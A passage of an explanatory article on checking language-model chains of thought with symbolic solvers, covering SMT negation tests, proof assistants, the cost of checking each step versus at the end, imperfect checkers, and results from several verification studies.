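# Checking a language model's reasoning step by step with a symbolic solver

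## What does it mean to put a symbolic solver inside a model's reasoning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Based on all the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. When a user asks for a proof or a step-by-step solution, the model generates the reasoning in the same way. Researchers call this written-out reasoning a chain of thought.

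A symbolic solver applies exact rules to statements in a formal language to decide whether they can all be true, whether a proof is valid, or what a calculation comes to. It cannot interpret a paragraph of English and offers little help in choosing which step to try next, so its limits are roughly the reverse of a language model's.

Putting a symbolic solver inside a model's reasoning means the solver checks steps while the model is still writing. After the model writes a step, a surrounding program pauses the model, passes the step to the solver, and adds the solver's answer to the text before the model continues. The model predicts each token from all of the text so far, so the answer can affect every later step. A solver that judges steps this way is called a checker. Most steps first need a formalization, a translation from ordinary language into the solver's language, which the model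 usually writes too.

### Why fluent text can contain an invalid step

Take a question x and a chain of steps s₁, …, sₙ. The probability that the model gives the whole chain is a product:

P(s₁, …, sₙ | x) = P(s₁ | x) · P(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · P(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how likely a step is to come next given the preceding text, not whether the step follows logically from it. Likely steps are often valid because the training data contain many correct arguments, but a wrong step in the right style can also be likely.

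In an example from *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered a textbook economics question about what happens to price elasticity (how strongly demand responds to price) as one moves up and to the left along a straight demand curve. The model correctly wrote that demand is more elastic at higher prices, but then treated the move up and to the left as a move to lower prices and concluded that elasticity falls. Each sentence sounds plausible on its own, but together they get the direction of the curve backwards and give the wrong answer.

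Cao and colleagues also formally checked the steps of many model-written chains. The checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains that ended in the right answer and 52.4% in chains that ended in a wrong one. Some of those failures probably come from bad formalization rather than bad reasoning, so 39.3% is an unreliable estimate of how often the models' logic failed. Still, a right answer is clearly weak evidence that the steps before it are correct.

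### Testing a claim by its negation

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The "theories" are things like integer arithmetic. The solver returns "sat" (satisfiable) if the constraints can all hold and "unsat" if they can't. Z3, from Microsoft, and cvc5 are two widely used SMT solvers.

A proof step asserts that something *must* be true, but the solver only determines whether things *can* be true. It can still check the step because a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment of values, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, as *Propositional Logic* explains in Microsoft's guide to Z3. To test a step, one gives the solver the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If no assignment satisfies them all, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises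 are, so the step is valid. Any assignment that does satisfy them is a counterexample.

Cao and colleagues supply a small case. Alice scores above Bob, Charlie scores below Alice, and Diana scores above Charlie. Who scores higher, Bob or Diana? Reasoning in plain language, the model claims that Diana beats Bob. In the input language that Z3 and cvc5 share, the test looks like this:

```
(declare-const alice Int)
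(declare-const bob Int)
(declare-const charlie Int)
(declare-const diana Int)
(assert (> alice bob))
(assert (< charlie alice))
(assert (> diana charlie))
(assert (not (> diana bob)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The first three `assert` lines are the premises and the fourth is the negated claim. The solver returns "sat", and `get-model` prints values that make all four lines true, for instance Alice 4, Bob 3, Diana 2, Charlie 1. With these values, the premises hold because 4 is above 3, 1 is below 4, and 2 is above 1, but the claim fails because Diana's 2 is not above Bob's 3, so the step is invalid.

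The premises don't establish that Bob beats Diana either. Replacing the fourth assertion with `(not (> bob diana))` tests that claim, and the solver again returns "sat", this time with an assignment such as Alice 4, Diana 3, Bob 2, Charlie 1. Since neither claim follows, the correct answer is that the premises don't determine the order of Bob and Diana.

If we ignore ties, five rankings of the four people fit the premises, and Diana is above Bob in all but one: Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie, the counterexample above. So "Diana is ahead" is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the premises. We might expect a system that works by likelihood to make this kind of mistake, though a single example can't establish that.

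The negation of "Diana scores above Bob" is "Diana scores no higher than Bob", which includes a tie. Suppose the only premise is that Alice scores at least as high as Bob, and the claim is that Alice scores above Bob. The claim doesn't follow, because they might tie. But someone who wrote the negation as "Bob scores above Alice" would get "unsat", because that contradicts the premise, and would wrongly accept the step.

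Testing both the claim and its opposite shows whether the premises establish the claim, contradict it, or leave it open. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this three-way classification when it runs a solver on each step of a chain of thought. It also checks that the premises can all be true together. Without this check, every claim would pass along with its opposite when the premises contradict each other, because if nothing satisfies the premises, nothing satisfies the premises plus a denial of the claim.

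An "unsat" answer covers every case at once. Cao and colleagues show this with a demand curve example, using a model they had trained to call Z3. The model first computed the elasticity at five points on one curve and got values from 0.11 at the lower right to 9.00 at the upper left. These values don't prove that elasticity follows the same pattern on other curves. The model then wrote a script with two arbitrary points on an arbitrary line P = a − bQ, where the second point had the higher price and the lower quantity. Elasticity on such a line is P/Q times a constant, so the script added the constraint P₂/Q₂ ≤ P₁/Q₁ to state that elasticity does not rise. Z3 returned "unsat", which means that elasticity rises towards the upper left on every line of that kind.

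### Three kinds of checker and what they return

An SMT solver can return more than a verdict. After "sat" it can print the satisfying values. After "unsat" it can print what cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* calls an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that can't all be true together. Suppose we add to the example the premise that Charlie scores above Bob. Diana is above Charlie, so the claim that Diana beats Bob now follows. A small core would contain those two premises and the negated claim, and leave out both facts about Alice. (Solvers try to keep cores small but don't guarantee the smallest.) cvc5 can also produce a proof of the "unsat" verdict, which an independent program can check. The third verdict, "unknown", means that the solver's method didn't settle the problem or that it ran out of time or memory. "Unknown" is different from "open". In the original example the solver settled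 both queries, and the two answers together showed that the premises don't fix the order of Diana and Bob.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. The user or the model writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics. Between tactics, the proof state consists of the available assumptions and the goals still open. According to *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, a tactic either succeeds, leaving a list of new goals that may be empty, or fails because it can make no progress. The proof is complete when no goals remain. To prove "A and B", for example, one tactic can split the goal into A and B, and later tactics can prove each one.

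When a tactic fails, the proof assistant prints an error message. The Lean manual includes an attempt to prove 1 ≠ 1 with the tactic `decide`, which fails with the message that the proposition is false. More often, the message only reports that the tactic does not apply to the goal, so the goal may be false or the tactic may be a poor choice. A failed tactic therefore gives less information than a counterexample from an SMT solver. Successes are very trustworthy, because Lean's tactics build a complete proof in a more basic language and a small program, the kernel, checks that proof. A bug in a tactic can produce a confusing message, but it won't make the kernel accept a wrong proof.

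The third kind, an execution engine, computes the result of a step instead of judging a result that the model has written. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents one for three families of elementary mathematics problems. The model picks an operation and its arguments, and the engine applies them to the current state and returns the new state with a certificate that the computation is right. One operation subtracts a square from an expression. For example, to show that x² + 6x + 13 is never negative, the model can choose to subtract (x + 3)². The engine returns the remainder, 4, which is 2², so the expression is a sum of two squares and can't be negative. If the model chooses (x + 2)² instead, the remainder is 2x + 9, which the operation's rule doesn't allow because it still contains x. Since the engine computes the remainder, the model can't get it wrong, but it can still choose a bad operation.

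| Returned item | SMT solver | Proof assistant | Execution engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | sat, unsat or unknown | tactic succeeds or fails | operation legal or illegal |
| Location | constraints that clash | the tactic that failed, and the goal at that point | the operation that failed |
| Reason | a proof, or a cause for "unknown" | error message | certificate for a legal step |
| Counterexample | values for every variable | rarely; a few tactics can show a goal false | none |
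| New state | none | goals still open | result of the step |

Real systems mix these kinds. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs (2026)* describes a checker for proofs that two programs behave alike. The checker tests the proof's structure against a fixed set of rules, much as a proof assistant would, and passes the remaining logical claims to cvc5.

### Four arrangements

A checker can run at different points in the process, and comparing systems that run it at different points causes a lot of confusion. Suppose a model is prone to a mistake at step three of a ten-step proof.

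The model writes all ten steps in a single pass. No checker runs, so the mistake reaches the reader along with everything that depends on it.

In an end check that only filters, the model writes all ten steps, then a checker examines the finished proof and a program keeps or discards it. The program may also sample a hundred proofs and keep those that pass, which can help the reader a lot. But the model writes every proof from the same question, so the hundredth is as likely as the first to contain the mistake at step three.

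In an end check with revision, the checker again examines the finished proof, but its answer goes back to the model, which uses it to write a new version. By then the model has written seven steps that build on the mistake, and it may have to replace them all.

In a step check, the checker examines each step, or each small group of steps, before the model continues. If it checks every step, it finds a mistake at step three before the model writes step four.

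The single pass and the filtering end check are open loop, meaning the model never receives feedback on whether its proof is correct. The end check with revision and the step check are closed loop, meaning the checker's result returns to the model, which uses it in what it writes next. The terms come from engineering, where a heater with a thermostat is closed loop because the room's temperature affects what the heater does, unlike a heater on a timer. The end check with revision returns feedback after a whole proof, and the step check returns it after a step or so.

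In Cao and colleagues' notation, x is the input, sᵢ is step i, fᵢ is the formal version of that step, and vᵢ is the checker's result on it. In a single pass, the model draws the next step from P(sᵢ₊₁ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ). With a step check, it draws the next step from P(sᵢ₊₁ | x, s₁, f₁, v₁, …, sᵢ, fᵢ, vᵢ). The model can now use the checker's results, but the formula doesn't require it to, so some designers put a controlling program in charge. In Hu and colleagues' system, when a step scores too low, that program returns to the last accepted step and prompts the model again with the accepted steps and a short account of the failure.

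A step check, in the sense used here, tests a step before the model has finished its response. Hu and colleagues point to two earlier systems, LogicReward and VeriCoT, that test each step but only after the response is complete, which makes them end checks. Hu and colleagues object that an early error can corrupt the steps after it and make later correction harder, and *SymStep (2026)* raises the same objection to systems that translate a finished chain for a solver. This seems plausible to me for long proofs, but it is an argument about mechanism, and only measurement can settle how much the timing matters.

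### What the guarantee covers

A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid step and complete if it accepts every valid one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Having both is hard, and for some kinds of mathematics it is impossible, because no program can decide every statement about whole numbers that involves addition and multiplication. Designers generally keep soundness and give up some completeness, so a valid step sometimes comes back as "unknown" or as a failed tactic, and they have to decide how to treat these results. Hu and colleagues give partial credit to steps with these results, because a step the solver can't verify may still be correct.

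Soundness also covers only how the checker handles formal text. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of translation into formal logic, illustrates this with a formula about cubes. Nothing in the formula determines that the symbol "Cube" means a cube, so replacing it with "P₁" throughout makes no logical difference.

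In the Diana example, one wrong symbol is enough to make a sound checker accept an invalid step. Suppose the model translates "Charlie scores below Alice" as `(> charlie alice)` instead of `(< charlie alice)`. The premises now put Diana above Charlie, Charlie above Alice, and Alice above Bob, so Diana must score above Bob. The solver correctly returns "unsat" for the negated claim, and the step passes.

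## How much should checking each step help, in theory?

Suppose a proof has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. The proof is right only if every step is, so a single unchecked pass produces a right proof with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ (the product law). With ε = 0.05, this is about 36% for a 20-step proof and about 0.6% for a 100-step proof.

Under the product law, failures become common when nε, the expected number of wrong steps, gets near one. Well below that, a checker has little to fix. With ε = 0.001, a single pass through 100 steps succeeds 90% of the time. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a strong OpenAI model, on chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem needs the previous answer. Given a whole chain in one call, the model got every link right in 64 of 70 chains, which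 by the product law is an error rate of about 0.6% per link. When it solved one link at a time and a separate call accepted or rejected each answer, it got all 70 chains right, but read about two and a half times as much input. On a harder task, chains of arithmetic on 16-digit numbers, the same model erred on 4.9% of steps, so ε = 0.05 is a fair value for hard steps.

### Redrawing the proof or redrawing the step

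We now add a perfect checker, which accepts every right step and rejects every wrong one. We measure work by the number of steps the model writes, and for now we ignore the work of checking them.

If each step independently fails with probability ε, a proof of n steps passes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an end check that only filters, the model writes whole proofs until one passes, which takes 1/(1 − ε)ⁿ proofs on average, or n/(1 − ε)ⁿ steps. With a step check, the model redraws only the rejected step, so each step takes 1/(1 − ε) tries on average and the whole proof takes n/(1 − ε). At 100 steps and ε = 0.05, the model writes about 16,900 steps with the end check and about 105 with the step check.

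In that comparison, the step check both stops the model at its first mistake and keeps the steps before it. A checker that stopped the proof at the first wrong step but made the model start again from step one would separate the two effects. The model would then need about 3,360 steps, by the standard formula for the expected wait until n successes in a row. Stopping early therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5, and keeping the accepted steps cuts it by a further factor of 32.

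An end check with revision can also keep accepted steps. Suppose the checker finds the first wrong step in a finished proof and the model rewrites the proof from that step on. Step i fails ε/(1 − ε) times on average, and each failure requires rewriting n − i + 1 steps. Adding these up gives about 366 steps.

| What the model does after an error (ε = 0.05, free checks) | Expected steps written | n = 20 | n = 100 |
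|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the proof, then redraws all of it | n/(1 − ε)ⁿ | 56 | 16,900 |
| Stops at the error, then redraws from step one | (1/(1 − ε)ⁿ − 1)/ε | 36 | 3,360 |
| Finishes the proof, then rewrites from the first error on | n + n(n + 1)ε/(2(1 − ε)) | 31 | 366 |
| Stops at the error, then redraws that step | n/(1 − ε) | 21 | 105 |

Most of the theoretical gain at 100 steps comes from keeping the part of the proof that has already passed. Checking each step before the next one is written, rather than checking at the end, increases the gain by a further factor of about 1 + nε/2, which is 3.5 here. The third row is based on the generous assumption that the end check finds the exact faulty step, and on the assumption that the model leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

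### When checks cost something

Suppose one check takes as much work as writing c steps. Checking every step then brings the total work to the equivalent of writing n(1 + c)/(1 − ε) steps. If c is 5, which is plausible when the model has to write a formalization for each check, the 100-step proof takes the equivalent of about 632 steps instead of 105.

The model can check less often. Suppose it writes k steps, runs one check on the segment, and redraws the whole segment if the check fails. One attempt costs k + c and passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so a segment costs (k + c)/(1 − ε)ᵏ on average. There are n/k segments, and the total is

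(n/k)(k + c)/(1 − ε)ᵏ

Setting k = 1 gives the step check and k = n gives the end check. For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and c = 5:

| Steps between checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 632 | 259 | 251 | 349 | 17,700 |

Checking every 10 steps takes well under half as much total work as checking every step. Zhao and colleagues derive the best spacing, k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c) with β = −ln(1 − ε). In this example k* is about 7.7, and checking every 8 steps brings the total to about 246, so small departures from the best spacing hardly matter. When checks take little work and errors are rare, k* is close to √(c/ε), which is similar to the rule engineers use to decide how often a long computation should save its state.

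They also tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, using 16-step arithmetic chains and a program that checked each segment perfectly. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Among the spacings they tried, the formula predicted that the least total work would come from checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, the last of which means a single check at the end. The measurements agreed.

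The formula assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however long the segment is. That holds if the checker needs only the state before and after the segment. If it has to read every step, the work grows with k, and if the work is exactly proportional to k, k = 1 is best again. Translating a proof line by line for a solver is probably closer to the proportional case. If a check takes a fixed amount of work v plus η per step, the same rule for k* applies with c replaced by v/(1 + η). If four of the five units in the example go to formalizing each step and one is fixed, the best spacing falls from about eight steps to two.

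### When the checker makes mistakes

The translator can formalize a step incorrectly, as with the swapped symbol in the Diana and Bob example, and the solver can answer "unknown" on a valid step. Together they make an imperfect checker. Let a be the probability that it accepts a wrong step (its false acceptance rate) and r the probability that it rejects a right one (its false rejection rate).

On each attempt the model writes a wrong step that passes with probability εa, and a right step that passes with probability (1 − ε)(1 − r). Every other attempt ends in a rejection and a redraw. An accepted step is therefore wrong with probability

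q = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)(1 − r))

With ε = 0.05, a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, q is about 0.55%. The checker cuts the error rate per step by a factor of nine, so a 100-step proof is right with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, about 58%, against 0.6% without a checker. The model writes about 110 steps to get 100 accepted.

An end check could run this same checker on every line of a finished proof and accept only proofs with no rejected lines. The accepted proof would also be right 58% of the time, but finding one would take about 16,400 proofs. In this model, the timing of the checks affects how much text the language model must generate to get an accepted proof, but not how likely that proof is to be right.

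Extra retries don't make the accepted steps more reliable either. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a loop that keeps the first candidate to pass and gives up after a fixed number of tries. More retries make the loop less likely to give up, but q depends only on the model and the checker. The paper also shows that guaranteeing a 95% chance of a correct 100-step proof requires q below 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about one wrong step in 2,000 accepted. In the example, q is eleven times that limit, and a would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% to meet it.

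Requiring each step to pass two checks raises the 58% to about 94% if the checks err independently. But a solver given the same formula twice will normally return the same verdict, so the second check helps only if a new formalization of the step has different mistakes. Zhao and colleagues tested a language model as the checker and found that its error rate depended on the candidate it was checking, which suggests that some wrong steps would pass repeated checks.

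Another option is to combine a quick check at every step with an occasional perfect check of a whole segment. In an example from the same researchers, ε is 0.05 and compute is measured in units of one step. The quick check takes 0.2 units, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, while the perfect check takes 2 units. Over 1,020 steps, using only segment checks takes 1.81 units per step of proof. Using only quick checks takes 1.63, because each step needs two of them to keep the risk of a wrong proof under 5%. Using one quick check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41, and the result is always right.

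### When correction does harm

All of this assumes that the model throws a rejected step away and draws a new one. Many loops ask for a repair instead, and then a false alarm can do damage, because the model may turn a right step into a wrong one. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models this with four rates. The catch rate is the probability that the checker flags a wrong step, and the fix rate is the probability that the model then repairs it. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the checker flags a right step, and the breakage rate is the probability that the needless correction ruins it. After one round, a step is right with probability

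(1 − ε)(1 − false alarm × breakage) + ε × catch × fix

The loop lowers reliability whenever (1 − ε) × false alarm × breakage is larger than ε × catch × fix. At ε = 0.05 there are 19 right steps for every wrong one, so even rare false alarms matter. With a catch rate of 20%, a fix rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a breakage rate of 20%, the loop repairs 0.75% of all steps and breaks 0.95%, so the model would do better without it. Redrawing is safer because it makes accepted steps worse than unchecked ones only if a is greater than 1 − r, meaning that the checker is more likely to accept a wrong step than a right one.

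Dastidar measured most of these rates in an agent sold by the company Leni. The agent edited spreadsheets, an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculated every formula, and a small trained model compared the results with the instructions. Over 397 tasks, the check flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets (20%) and none of the 357 correct ones. The agent repaired 6 of the 8. Checking and repair accounted for 1.5 points of the agent's 11-percentage-point advantage over the bare model on the benchmark, and prompting and the surrounding software accounted for the rest.

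This is a vendor's evaluation of its own product, and the rates are for whole tasks, not steps. They are still a useful warning about catch rates, because a checker with these rates at each step of a 100-step proof with ε = 0.05 would raise success only from 0.6% to 1.3%. Dastidar's model also predicts that the gain grows with chain length. An earlier analysis of long tool-using tasks seemed to confirm this, but after Dastidar corrected a scoring error, the gain on those tasks was about one point, much the same as on spreadsheets.

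### Errors that cluster

The product law requires less independence between steps than it appears to. The probability that all n steps are right is the probability that the first is right, times the probability that the second is right given that the first was, and so on, so only the error rates that follow a correct beginning enter the product. A wrong step may make later steps worse, as in a model that Liu and colleagues sketch but don't fit to data, but this doesn't change the chance of a flawless proof. It does matter for revision, where the language model has to work with a draft that contains errors.

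Uneven error rates change the numbers, and the direction depends on where the unevenness lies. Hard steps scattered through a proof strengthen the case for checking each step. Suppose 90 of the 100 steps are always right and the other 10 are wrong half the time. The average error rate is still 5%, but a single pass succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Redrawing whole proofs until one is correct takes about 102,000 steps on average, while redrawing only the wrong steps takes 110.

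Suppose instead that half of all proofs are easy, with ε = 0.01, and half are hard, with ε = 0.09. The average is again 5%, but a single pass succeeds about 18% of the time, because it gets 37% of the easy proofs and almost none of the hard ones. Someone who applied the product law to the average would predict 0.6% and badly overstate what a checker adds. A benchmark of mixed difficulty will tend to have this second kind of unevenness, in which error rates differ between proofs.

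Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one state of the arithmetic chain to another, so a single pooled rate described the samples poorly. The product law still came close on average, predicting 45 correct chains in 100 when the model got 51. They also prove a version of the segment formula that doesn't assume errors are independent. If the error rate after any correct sequence of steps lies between two values, the expected cost lies between the formula's results for those values. With rates between 2% and 10%, for example, a 100-step proof checked every 10 steps at c = 5 has an expected cost between 184 and 430.

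### Steps that keep failing

That version requires the bounds on the error rate to still hold after every failed attempt, and real models can break this condition. Failing a step once is evidence that the step is hard for the model, so the next attempt may fail for the same reason.

The arithmetic experiments of Liu and colleagues show how much this can matter. They gave open models 32 attempts at each of 50 problems in many conditions. On three-digit addition in base 7, a small DeepSeek model solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a larger DeepSeek model solved 14% at the first attempt but only 84% within 32. If every problem had offered the same 14% chance at every attempt, the model would have solved more than 99%, so the failures were concentrated on certain problems. The attempts were complete answers rather than proof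 steps, and a problem unsolved after 32 attempts might still be solvable with more.

In a simple mixture model, a share φ of steps is impossible for the language model, and it fails each of the others with probability η per try. The chance that it still has no right candidate for a step after R tries is φ + (1 − φ)ηᴿ, which never falls below φ. If φ is 0.5%, about 39% of 100-step proofs contain an impossible step, and the language model can't finish them even with a perfect checker and unlimited redraws.

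This is the main weakness of the best-known convergence result for such loops. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) describe program verification as a Markov chain, a process whose next move depends only on its present state. The model must write code, get it to compile, find loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop runs) and pass an SMT solver, in that order. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, which they call the error-reduction probability, and after a failure the model tries the same stage again. They prove that the process reaches a verified program with probability 1 and takes 4/δ attempts on average, since each of the four stages takes an average of 1/δ. This is the step-check formula with n = 4, checking effort set to zero and δ in place of 1 − ε.

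The theorem assumes that δ is above zero, the same at all four stages, and unaffected by earlier failures. Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 trials, and the results closely matched 4/δ. But the trials drew random numbers from the distribution the theorem assumes, so they confirm the arithmetic and provide no evidence about language models.

The values of δ that they collect from other work, between 0.36 and 0.88, are mostly success rates over a benchmark. They list 0.479 as the single-attempt rate for Baldur, a system that writes Isabelle proofs, but it is the share of theorems that Baldur proved when allowed 64 attempts at each. If every attempt at every theorem had succeeded with probability 0.479, 64 attempts would have proved practically all of them.

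The paper's bound on long runs also needs correcting, because it is too low. It puts the chance of needing more than k attempts at no more than a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, which ignores the many ways failures can spread over four stages. With δ = 0.5, the true chance of needing more than 20 attempts is the chance of fewer than four heads in 20 coin tosses, about 0.13%, but the bound gives less than 0.002%. An engineer who set a time limit from this bound would cut off far more runs than planned.

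### More than one valid next step

Without a checker, a model can sample each step several times and keep the most common version. If right answers always agree and ε = 0.05, seven votes per step give a 100-step chain about a 98% chance of being correct. That takes 700 sampled steps, against 105 with a perfect checker. Zhao and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems the number of votes per step must grow with the logarithm of the chain's length, while a perfect checker needs no such increase. In their arithmetic chains, each state has exactly one right successor, and voting with 15 samples made no wrong decisions in 96. But a proof usually has several valid next steps, which can split the vote and let a common mistake win. A checker avoids this problem because it judges each candidate separately.

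Step checks still reduce the number of tries when many continuations are valid. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a sampling problem, where the aim is to produce valid outputs in the same relative proportions as the model does. It shows that redrawing whole outputs can take a number of tries that doubles with every step, while redrawing single steps takes about two tries per step. Redrawing single steps this way requires a checker that computes the value of a partial output, which is the probability that the model will complete it successfully. A solver that tests validity doesn't compute this probability.

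Small errors in the estimated value add up. In one of their examples, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is valid if it contains no c. The checker rejects every c but slightly overrates strings that end in a. Every output is therefore valid, but the mix of a's and b's drifts from the right one by an amount that grows with the square root of the length. Something similar could happen with a solver that verifies algebraic steps more often than equally valid steps of other kinds. Redrawing would push the proof towards algebra, even if algebra doesn't lead to the conclusion.

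Their remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes erases steps it has already accepted. It treats partial outputs as points on a tree and moves randomly forwards or backwards among them, with odds set by the model's probabilities and the checker's scores. In the long run, the finished outputs come out in the right proportions even when the scores of partial ones are somewhat off. Backtracking also lets the algorithm use information that arrives late. In another of their examples, the checker's score lags one step behind, so it can't help choose the current step but can show that the previous one was bad. A loop that only redraws the current step can't use that evidence. If an earlier valid choice has led to a step the model can't do, the loop keeps trying that step until its retries run out.

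## How does step-by-step checking compare with one check at the end?

In theory, checking each step saves the most work when proofs are long and individual steps are hard. Most experiments with real models instead test whether a model does better when it gets any feedback from a checker. They compare a single pass with a check at the end, usually followed by revision. Only a few experiments check between steps, and those also change other parts of the system.

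### Returning a finished answer for revision

Pan, Albalak and colleagues built an early form of the loop, Logic-LM, in 2023. A language model translates a whole question into a formal language, a solver works on the translation, and the model repairs the translation over several rounds. Logic-LM++, its 2024 successor, refined translations in the same way. The solver does the deduction, so the model has to state the problem correctly. Later researchers extended the loop to more kinds of problem, or used the solver to check the model's own reasoning.

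Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, use a check at the end and let the model revise its work. The model writes a complete program in answer-set programming, a language for rules with exceptions, such as "a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin". A solver called clingo then searches for sets of facts that fit all the rules, and the model either approves the result or rewrites the program. In their earlier systems, the model wrote a program once and could not correct it, and the researchers had to write prompts or background rules for each type of problem.

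One study tested five models on 1,000 problems, including logic grids, unusual sudokus, planning puzzles and reasoning with exceptions. The models alone got 51.3% right on average. When each model wrote one program and the solver clingo ran it, accuracy rose about 3 points to 54.6%. When the model also received clingo's output and could revise its work, accuracy rose another 23 points to 78.0%, after an average of 2.18 revisions.

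Much of that gain came from repairing programs that clingo couldn't run. On three sets of puzzles, the four stronger models left 360 programs with syntax errors when they had no chance to revise and 18 when they did. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127, and the number whose rules contradicted each other or the puzzle fell only from 116 to 104.

The model also decides when to stop, so it is part of the checker. Of the answers they approved, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 5.1% and DeepSeek V3 on 37.3%. Revision also sometimes lowered scores. On one set of problems about exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.5% with its first programs and 93.8% with revision.

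### Proofs that two programs behave alike

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* grades models' proofs using only a checker. Each task is to prove that two programs are equivalent, meaning that on every permitted input they either both run forever or both stop with the same outputs. The benchmark has 200 equivalent pairs, 100 in each of two small invented languages. Five models attempted all of them: GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna from OpenAI, Opus-5.5 from Anthropic, and the open models GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B.

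A proof is a chain of relational claims. Each claim pairs a fragment of one program with a fragment of the other and has the form "if this relation holds between their variables beforehand, that relation holds afterwards." Suppose one program runs x := x + 1 while the other runs y := y + 2. A model can write the claim that if y = 2x before these commands, then y = 2x after them. The rule for assignments reduces this claim to the implication that if y = 2x, then y + 2 = 2(x + 1). The solver cvc5 can confirm that implication.

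To join two claims, the model must show that the relation left by the first pair of fragments implies the relation the second pair starts from. cvc5 must check these implications separately, because claims can all be true and still not fit together. In 542 first responses, cvc5 confirmed every claim the model had left unproved, but 32 of those responses still contained a false connection. One proof by Opus-5.5 allowed a variable to equal 3 where the next part of the argument needed it to equal 2.

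The researchers first had each model write proofs in a single pass and checked them only at the end. The checker accepted 564 of the 1,000 proofs (56.4%). When the models only had to give a verdict and explain it in plain language, their verdicts were right 90.6% of the time, though the right answer was always "equivalent."

The assisted workflow checks the proof at the end and lets the model revise it. The model writes a complete proof, and if the response doesn't parse, the model has to correct it. The program then prompts the model to derive the claims it had assumed. The rules and cvc5 check the whole proof and return a list of problems, each attached to a step. The model edits the proof for at most two rounds. Acceptance rose to 79.7%.

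Opus-5.5 gained the most, going from 54.5% to 97.5%. GPT-6-Luna rose from 40.5% to 73.5% and GLM-5.3 from 53.0% to 79.5%. GPT-6.1-Sol started at 94%, so it had little room to improve. Judging from the totals, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 40% to only about 50%.

The chance of recovery depended on how the first proof failed:

| First failure | Rejected first proofs | Accepted in the end | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
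| A step that breaks a rule or doesn't match its premises | 159 | 125 | 78.6% |
| A response that doesn't parse | 170 | 126 | 74.1% |
| A local claim or connection that cvc5 refutes | 61 | 35 | 57.4% |
| A proof of the wrong goal | 46 | 17 | 37.0% |

The first two rows account for 251 of the 303 recoveries. The errors in these rows are mostly in how the proof was written down, and the models fixed them more easily than false claims.

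The assisted models also got more attempts, so the 23-point rise isn't the effect of feedback alone. The study has no comparison group that simply drew more proofs, but the first-response pass rates give an upper bound on its success rate. Opus-5.5 passed 54.5% of the time, so at least one of three fresh proofs would have passed on at most 1 − 0.455³, or 90.6%, of tasks, and on fewer if failures cluster on particular tasks. With assistance, Opus-5.5 exceeded this bound, though 58 of its 200 first responses were malformed and the workflow gave it extra tries at the format. GLM-5.3 and GPT-6-Luna finished below their bounds of 89.6% and 78.9%, so extra draws alone might have done as well for those two models.

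The workflow also lost about 70 proofs that had passed at first. The 564 accepted first proofs and 303 recoveries add up to 867, but only 797 tasks ended with an accepted proof. The likely cause is the stage where the model replaces its assumptions with derivations, because the program checks the derivations only after inserting them. Keeping every accepted first proof would have raised the success rate to 86.7%. The researchers had reason to push the models further, since an accepted proof can leave nearly all the work to cvc5. Among the first responses, 38 of GPT-6-Luna's 81 accepted proofs and 50 of Qwen's 80 derived nothing about any statement in the programs themselves.

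### Checking a finished chain of thought

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to ordinary prose. A language model writes a complete chain of thought, a translator turns each step into a formula, and Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what came before. If it doesn't, VeriCoT prompts a model for a missing premise from the question, the source document or common sense. For example, if a question says only that Charlie was born in 2005, the step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step passes. If no acceptable premise makes the step follow, VeriCoT marks it as ungrounded. It can also mark a step as contradictory or untranslatable.

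Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, write a chain of reasoning and then revise it after seeing the errors found at each step. They compared the first chain with the revised one, so the comparison is between a single pass and a check at the end followed by revision.

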